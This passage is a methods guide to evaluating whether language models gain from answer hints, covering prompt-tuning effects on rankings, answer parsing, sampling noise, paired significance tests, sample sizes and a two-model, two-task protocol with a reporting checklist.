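A prompt can suit some models better than others, so the choice of prompt affects their ranking. In *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026), tuning the prompt for each model gave rankings that agreed only weakly with those from default prompts. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings) was below 0.5, so on average more than a quarter of model pairs changed order. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports a similar change on 559 chess puzzles, where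 Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook two models after tuning.

More reassuringly, *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, found that changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by only 14% of the gap between the best and worst models. Individual models still moved by as many as seven places in the ranking, because many in the middle had almost the same score. Large differences between models seem to survive a change of prompt, but small ones may not, and most differences in gains from hints are small.

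A careful study therefore reports results with both a fixed prompt and tuned prompts. The fixed-prompt result describes one procedure that anyone can repeat, while the tuned result is closer to what each model can do. Every model and every arm needs the same tuning effort, for example a choice among the same six prompts on the same practice questions. Tuning only the hint prompt would make the benefit of tuning look like a benefit of the hint. For both results, the study should average over several templates and use the same ones in every arm.

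### Answer parsing and sampling

The rules of the parser, the script that extracts the final answer, can inflate a measured gain. When Ariel and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-122B-A10B for a bare answer to GSM8K questions, it usually wrote the number without the box that the prompt required. It scored 11.4% when only boxed answers counted and 40.2% when any clear answer did. Its gain from chain-of-thought was therefore 85.4 points under the strict rule and 56.8 under the lenient one. An evaluator should apply one lenient parser to all arms, count unreadable and unfinished replies separately, and hand-check a sample of the replies that the strict and lenient rules score differently.

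Repeating an unchanged prompt is pointless under greedy decoding, and greedy decoding does not eliminate noise in the scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1. With one sampled answer per question, the variance of a score is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from sampling. Averaging several answers per question reduces the sampling part. Under greedy decoding, the model is always right on questions where its chance was above one half and always wrong where it was below. The variance is still 1/4, but it all comes from differences between questions, so repeated answers cannot reduce it.

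Miller therefore advises testing at the temperature of interest and averaging several answers. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, generating the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, which makes averaging worthwhile. The temperature may have little effect on the average. In a check with five models, a temperature of 0.7 changed the gains from chain-of-thought by less than a point.

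### Choosing the questions

An evaluator has to keep the tuning questions out of the test and also watch for questions that appeared with their answers in a model's training data. The model may recall such an answer without the hint, so the hint can't improve the result, or it may recall the answer only after the hint, which looks like better reasoning. If this affects one model more than the other, it distorts the comparison. New questions are the safest choice, and changing the numbers in old ones is an easier but partial remedy.

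Ceiling effects also distort the comparison. Suppose model A rises from 60% to 64% and model B from 90% to 92%. A gains twice as many points, but B loses 20% of its errors and A only 10%. The gain in points shows how many more questions a model will get right, while the share of errors removed accounts for how much room each model had to improve. That share is unreliable when few errors are left, as with GPT-4 on GSM8K. The best remedy is to use a task on which both models start between 30% and 80%. The study should also name its main measure before the test.

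Selecting questions that a model has just got wrong is a poor way to leave room for improvement. The model missed some of them by bad luck, so any second attempt will seem to help.

### Testing one gain

Comparisons should pair the results question by question, because differences in problem difficulty can otherwise distort them. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), attempts in which a trained model wrote itself a hint scored about half a point higher than attempts without one. But the model wrote such hints mostly on problems of medium difficulty. On the 45 problems with both kinds of attempt, attempts with a hint scored only slightly higher.

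GPT-4's gain of 0.6 points on GSM8K amounts to about 8 of 1,319 questions. To test it, an evaluator counts the questions that changed from wrong to right and those that changed from right to wrong. Zheng and colleagues did not publish these counts, so suppose that GPT-4 gained 20 questions and lost 12. If the hints had no effect on accuracy, each of the 32 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

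z = (gained − lost) / √(gained + lost) = 8 / √32 ≈ 1.4

By convention, a difference is significant when z exceeds 1.96, which happens by chance 5% of the time. McNemar's exact test calculates the coin-toss probability directly and is better when few answers change. It gives a 22% chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12.

With 8 gained and none lost, the net gain would be the same, but z would be 2.8 and the chance would be below 1%. The published number of calls narrows the possibilities a little. GPT-4 averaged 2.0507 calls per question, which is 67 calls in total beyond the minimum of two per question. Each changed answer takes at least one extra call, so at most 67 answers changed, and z is between about 1.0 and 2.8. The published totals therefore don't show whether the gain is real.

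Even a small trial can detect a very lopsided result. In a worked example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes 8 of 20 cases and breaks 1, and the exact test gives a p-value of 0.039. By contrast, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes two models that differed on 241 benchmark questions, but one got only one more question right than the other overall. Confirming a gap that small would take about 2.4 million questions.

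When each question has several answers, the evaluator averages the question's scores within each arm, takes the difference between the arms, and computes the standard error of these differences across questions. Counting every answer as a separate question would make the result look more certain than it is.

### Testing whether two models' gains differ

A significant gain for one model and a non-significant gain for another do not show that the first gained more. Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 questions:

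| | Gained | Lost | Net gain | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 40 | 4.0 points | 3.7 |
| Model B | 48 | 32 | 1.6 points | 1.8 |
| Difference between A and B | – | – | 2.4 points | 1.7 |

Model A's gain is clearly significant and model B's is not, but the difference between the two gains is not significant. The z for that difference is (40 − 16)/√200 ≈ 1.7, where 40 and 16 are the net gains and 200 is the total number of changes across both models. It is lower than the z for A's gain because the difference is smaller than that gain and includes the noise from both models.

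This shortcut assumes that the two models change their answers independently. A safer method subtracts B's change from A's on each question, where a change is 1, 0 or −1, and divides the average difference by its standard error.

The number of questions needed, according to Miller's formula, is roughly

n = 7.85 × v / δ²

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and v is the variance of the per-question differences. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of finding a true difference of that size at the 5% level. For one gain with a single answer per question, v is close to the share of answers that change. If 12% change, detecting a gain of 3 points takes about 1,050 questions. For the difference between two models' gains, v doubles to 0.24 and the number rises to about 2,100. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 4,700.

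A claim that stronger models gain more also requires measuring ability and gain in separate runs. If both measurements use the same baseline run and it happens to go badly, the model looks both weaker and more improved by the hint, which creates a false link between low ability and large gains. Ariel and colleagues avoided this by measuring accuracy and gain with different templates. A hint study can use one batch of plain answers to measure accuracy and another as the baseline for the gain.

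### A protocol for two models and two tasks

The following design tests whether two models benefit differently from answer hints. Its numbers are planning assumptions to replace with estimates from a pilot.

**Tasks.** One task is competition mathematics with numerical answers, and the other is question answering with short answers that combine facts from supplied documents. Neither is multiple-choice. Each has 1,400 new or altered questions, 200 for the pilot and 1,200 for the test.

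In a pilot, the evaluator chooses prompts from the same short list for each model and arm, repairs the parser, checks that both models' starting scores are between 30% and 80%, and estimates the variance. After the pilot, the prompts, the parser and the main comparison stay fixed.

**Arms.** Each model gives 16 plain answers per question, four under each of four templates. These provide the single answers, the votes, the first answers for the hint loop and the data for a coverage test. Plain re-asking and the irrelevant, right and wrong hints each take four calls, one per template. The wrong hints are a third model's mistakes, so both models receive the same ones. The own-hint loop runs four times, with a limit of five calls per run. If each run averages 1.5 calls beyond the first answer, the total is about 38 calls per question for each model, or roughly 180,000 for the whole test.

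For each model, the evaluator measures accuracy after one hinted call, once with the model's own hint and once with an irrelevant hint, and subtracts the second accuracy from the first. The main comparison tests whether this difference is larger for one model than for the other. Running the test separately on two tasks creates two chances of a false positive, so each test uses a 2.5% significance level, which raises the factor in the sample-size formula from 7.85 to 9.5.

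**Sample size.** If v is 0.12 per model with one answer per question, and 0.09 of that comes from sampling, detecting a 3-point difference between the models takes about 2,500 questions per task. Averaging four answers per question cuts the sampling part to a quarter, which lowers v to 0.0525 and the number of questions needed to about 1,100. This takes more calls in total, but good new questions are usually harder to get than calls.

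As a check, the evaluator compares two batches of plain answers from the same model, which should show no difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends this kind of null test and cites a finding that reported standard errors are typically 40% to 60% too small. It also sets in advance the largest difference that counts as none. Here that bound could be 3 points, and the models' gains would count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lay between −3 and 3.

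Finally, to test practical value, the evaluator runs each loop to its end and compares it with a vote and with plain re-asking under the same stopping rule, at an equal average number of tokens. Suppose a model's own hints beat irrelevant ones by 4.0 points for model A and 0.5 for model B. With the assumed variance, the 3.5-point difference has a z of about 3.7, which is good evidence that A benefits more from the content of its hints. If a vote beats A's loop, a user should still prefer the vote. If correct hints help B but its own do not, B can use hints but does not generate useful ones.

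### Reporting checklist

- Model versions, dates, temperature, reasoning effort and output limits
- The full text of every prompt, and how much tuning each model and arm received
- How the baseline works, and how often the model reasons or checks its answer in it
- Accuracy in all seven arms, with calls and tokens per question
- Questions gained and lost for each model, or the average change per question with its standard error
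- Gains in points and as a share of errors removed
- The difference between the models' gains, with a confidence interval
- Unreadable and unfinished replies in each arm
- The source of the questions, any overlap with training data, and which ones served for tuning
- Every comparison made, including those that found nothing
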